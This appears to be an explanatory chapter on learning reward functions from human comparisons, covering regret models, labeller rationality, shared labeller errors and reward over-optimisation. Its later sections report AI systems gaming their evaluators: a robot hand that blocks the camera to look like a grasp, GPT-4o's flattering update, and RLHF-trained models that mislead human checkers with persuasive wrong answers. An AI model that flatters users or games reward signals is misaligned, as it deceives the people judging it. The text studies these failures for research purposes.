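Most programs that learn from comparisons assume that people tend to prefer the segment with the higher return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet, so it has lost no points. In the other, it avoids a crash but scrapes the wall and loses a few points. The first clip has the higher return, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

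They propose that people judge how far each segment falls short of the best possible choices, a quantity called regret. Let V\*(s) be the highest return the agent can expect from state s onwards. Let Q\*(s, a) be the return it can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps:

regret = Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

The two models give different probabilities that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

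Return model: P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)))

Regret model: P(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

If actions have no random effects, a segment's regret is the best return available at its start, minus the sum of the segment's own return and the best return still available at its end. Suppose the rug robot starts at its usual place, where the best return available under the owner's reward is 4. The owner compares two clips, neither of which shows the robot on the rug.

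| Clip | Return | Best return still available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps along the long path | −2 | 6 | 4 − (−2 + 6) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the far side | −2 | 2 | 4 − (−2 + 2) = 4 |

The two clips have equal returns, so the return model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either. The regret model predicts a 98% chance that the owner chooses the first.

The models can also give different results when luck is involved. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a high return, but it was a poor choice, so its regret is high. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

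To test the models, the researchers taught people recruited online to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep and paid $1 or $2 per step, depending on the road surface. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. On comparisons not used for fitting, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, and the return model about 54%. The improvement is modest, partly because neither model can predict a tie with confidence.

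The team then trained policies on rewards learned from these answers. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model with about 18 to 90 comparisons, and both always did with 180 or more. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons solely to help the return model, and without those its policies did worse than random driving.

This is good evidence for the regret model when people compare short clips and answers are scarce, but it comes from one small grid whose reward the participants had been taught. The regret model also fits the dog-training experiment, in which people's scores for a step depended on how the dog had behaved before.

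If people compare regret but a program assumes they compare returns, it will learn how much worse each step is than the best one and treat that as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error. For the rug robot, the learned "reward" would be zero for every step on the long path and negative for any step off it. The robot would still go round, but it would get no reward for arriving. The learned values would apply only to this room, because they describe which steps are best here rather than what the owner dislikes.

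Fitting a regret model takes more computation, since the program must estimate the best possible behaviour under every reward function it tests. The model also assumes that labellers can recognise the best choice, which is less likely when they know little about the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the return model remains appealing because it is simpler and much research builds on it. The paper tries to reduce the mismatch by influencing people to answer the way the preference model predicts, rather than by changing the model to fit people.

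The choice of model matters less for chatbots. Knox and colleagues show that the two models agree if both segments start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. Two complete replies to the same prompt meet these conditions.

### Overestimating people's reliability

The program also has to assume a value for the rationality coefficient β. This value matters if the scale of the reward is fixed, as in the rug example, or if the program combines different kinds of answer. It hardly matters if the program learns only from comparisons and can scale the learned reward freely.

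Suppose the owner minds the rug but picks the short path by pressing the wrong key. The program starts with a 50% probability that the rug penalty is 3 points per cell.

| Assumed β | Probability of the 3-point penalty after the mistake | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | Goes round the rug |
| 1 | 2% | Crosses it |
| 5 | About 1 in 500 million | Crosses it |

A low β also makes the program learn more slowly from correct answers. At β = 0.1, it needs seven or eight correct answers to become as confident as it would after one at β = 1.

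Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) show in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating a person's rationality, β, usually does more harm than underestimating it. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is among those that best fit the answers, whatever the assumed β. But the probability of a mistaken answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore advise choosing a low value when in doubt.

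A better solution is to estimate β separately for each kind of answer. Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward function and asked them to answer as if it were their own. The program could then find the β that best explained their answers. In simulated grid worlds, this calibration used four known rewards with five answers each. When the simulated people were unreliable, the calibrated β led to much better rewards than the usual β = 1 and did nearly as well as the true β.

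Calibration also helped with some systematic biases. It improved the rewards learned from simulated people who were short-sighted or who noticed only the most intense moments of a run. It did not improve those learned from people who were too optimistic about what would happen, because no single β described their behaviour well.

The value of β also affects which type of question is most useful. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, but less informative when they were unreliable. An unreliable demonstrator can choose from a wide range of actions, many of which reveal little about the reward. A comparison allows only two answers, and the program can pick a pair that makes both informative. The common procedure of starting with demonstrations and then refining the reward with comparisons can therefore be wrong for someone who finds the controls difficult.

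This was tested with seven people in a grid with deliberately unreliable controls. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from their demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the program could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. The study was small, and outside the laboratory it may be hard to get people to answer according to a reward that isn't their own.

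### Mistakes that more labellers cannot fix

Random mistakes are relatively easy to deal with. If three labellers each independently make a mistake 10% of the time, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Reward models can also learn from very noisy answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulated 300,000 comparisons of chatbot replies in which 33.6% of the answers were reversed, mostly for pairs of similar quality. With more of these answers, the reward models still selected better replies, and the improvement followed much the same pattern as with perfect answers.

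Fatigue and changing standards cause errors that are less random. A labeller who tires during a session makes more mistakes about the agent's latest behaviour, which is often what the program most needs to learn about. Kharyal and colleagues found substantial differences between the people who rated their robots. They learned a separate reward for each person to avoid mixing standards, but a developer who wants one agent for everyone still has to reconcile those rewards.

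Experts disagree too, as they did in the study of AI safety research proposals. Asking more experts helps if they disagree because of independent mistakes, but not if they share a misconception. If they want different things, a majority vote overrules the minority.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports figures that suggest people often make the same mistakes. Experienced student programmers judged whether programs were correct. The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63, while the correlation between people's verdicts and actual correctness was 0.49. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two people's verdicts would have been only 0.49², or 0.24. They were therefore often wrong about the same programs, so a majority vote would have corrected only some of their errors.

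### Behaviour that only looks right

An agent can learn to exploit mistakes that people make consistently. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The labellers rewarded this because it looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image as visual cues. Like other repairs to a reward, this fix required somebody to notice the problem first.

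People can also reward a chatbot for telling them what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

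OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Giving user ratings more weight can make the reward favour a flattering reply over a candid one, even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal gives the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.88 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70.

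OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, which it later called the wrong decision. Its account is strong evidence that approval can mislead both training and testing, but weaker evidence about the role of the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI made several changes at once and published no test that separated their effects.

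### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Wen and colleagues tested this by asking people to check a language model's work from before and after reinforcement learning. In one task, the model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each program. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer or program as correct.

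| Task | Source of the training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | People's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed. People spent at least as much time checking the trained model's work, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

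*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, challenges the experiment. The training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never received the passages. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts.

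Chandna and colleagues repeated the question task with general chatbot preferences, using the full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they restored the shortened passages and kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, so access to the full passages accounted for much of the improvement.

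They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, and they accept that optimising for approval can encourage models to mislead people. Together, the two papers suggest that training makes wrong answers more persuasive when the reward can't distinguish truth from plausibility. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, which supports this reading. Neither paper shows how often the problem occurs when both the language model and the reward model have the information they need.

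### How over-optimisation unfolds

A learned reward can also be wrong about behaviour that people would have judged correctly. It is most accurate for behaviour similar to the examples people compared. As the agent searches for higher scores, it moves away from those examples and finds behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly. This leads to what researchers call over-optimisation, in which true performance at first improves along with the learned reward, then falls while the learned reward keeps rising.

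*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this pattern in language models. Collecting enough human answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons the large model had labelled, optimised against the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one.

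They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become. If d is the square root of this divergence, the true reward R follows one of two curves, depending on how the responses are optimised:

Picking the best of n responses: R = d × (a − b × d)

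Reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The first describes the early gain and the second how strongly over-optimisation counteracts it. For best-of-n selection, the true reward peaks at d = a / 2b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the curve looks like this:

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
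| About 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| About 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| About 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| About 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Simple random error in the learned reward can't fully explain these curves. If the errors were only independent, normally distributed noise, some responses would be selected because they scored well by chance, but the true reward would keep rising. The true reward eventually falls, so the errors must be larger or of a different kind in the unusual responses that optimisation finds.

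Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for response length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. These findings support Rafailov and colleagues' suspicion that overoptimization caused their DPO model's decline late in training.

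### Keeping the agent within reach of the evidence

More comparisons make the learned reward safer to optimise. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, all the models improved with more data. Using four times as many answers helped considerably, but training four times on the same answers gave no benefit.

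The returns diminish quickly, however. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on how much a fixed set of M comparisons can improve the average true reward:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large enough, 1,000 comparisons limit the gain to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ, so a thousandfold increase in comparisons raises the limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests that K should grow roughly with the logarithm of pM. Letting the policy move further than that gives the agent room to exploit errors without raising the limit.

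Their experiments support the slow growth. The team used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to answer the comparisons, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best true reward rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Developers also can't easily measure p, so the rule can guide how they change K but can't give them a precise value.

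Developers usually use the KL penalty described earlier to limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its true reward at any given distance was no better. They caution that other training settings might give a different result. To choose the penalty's strength, developers need a measure of performance other than the learned reward, because the learned reward alone doesn't show when the true reward has peaked.

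Ensembles can help identify scores that the program shouldn't trust. Suppose three reward models give an ordinary reply 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and a strange one 0.5, 1.0 and 6.0. The strange reply has the higher average, 2.5 compared with 2.0, but an agent that maximises the lowest score will choose the ordinary reply, because its lowest score is 1.9 rather than 0.5. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, although one of these, according to its title, found that they don't eliminate reward hacking. If all three models learned the same mistake from the same labellers, they will give similar wrong scores.

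Another way to address the problem is to keep collecting answers during training, which adds evidence about behaviour the agent has just discovered. Christiano and colleagues say these answers prevented their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The endless Pong rallies show what could happen without them. Aouad and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to this approach, because their proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without knowledge of earlier answers.

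All these measures keep the agent closer to what labellers would approve, but they can't correct the labellers' own mistakes. If people think a robot hand in front of an object is holding it, asking them again about the same view will produce the same wrong answer. Labellers need a second camera angle, more time or a way to check the result.

### What simulated labellers leave out

Much of the evidence for learning from human answers comes from programs that answer according to a known reward. This lets researchers collect hundreds of thousands of answers, repeat an experiment exactly and measure the true reward at every stage. The two studies that measured over-optimisation against a fixed true reward would have been difficult to do with people, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

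But a simulated labeller usually follows the same model of human judgement that the learning program uses. If that model is based on comparing returns, the experiment can't show that people compare something else. Knox and colleagues found evidence against the return model by collecting human answers. Simulated mistakes are also usually independent, whereas the student programmers misjudged the same code.

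Researchers can make simulations more realistic by adding biases, as Ghosal and colleagues did, but only biases they already know about. The tests with people by Ghosal and colleagues (seven participants) and Kharyal and colleagues (eight) were too small to show how a method would work across a large and varied group. More encouragingly, Christiano and colleagues found in a direct comparison that human answers were usually at least half as useful as perfect simulated ones. However, their main tests used tasks with a known score, where people could generally see what good behaviour looked like.

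In the robot hand example, a simulated labeller would have marked the false grasp as a failure because it can read the hand's exact position from the simulator, whereas the people watching saw only the camera's view.
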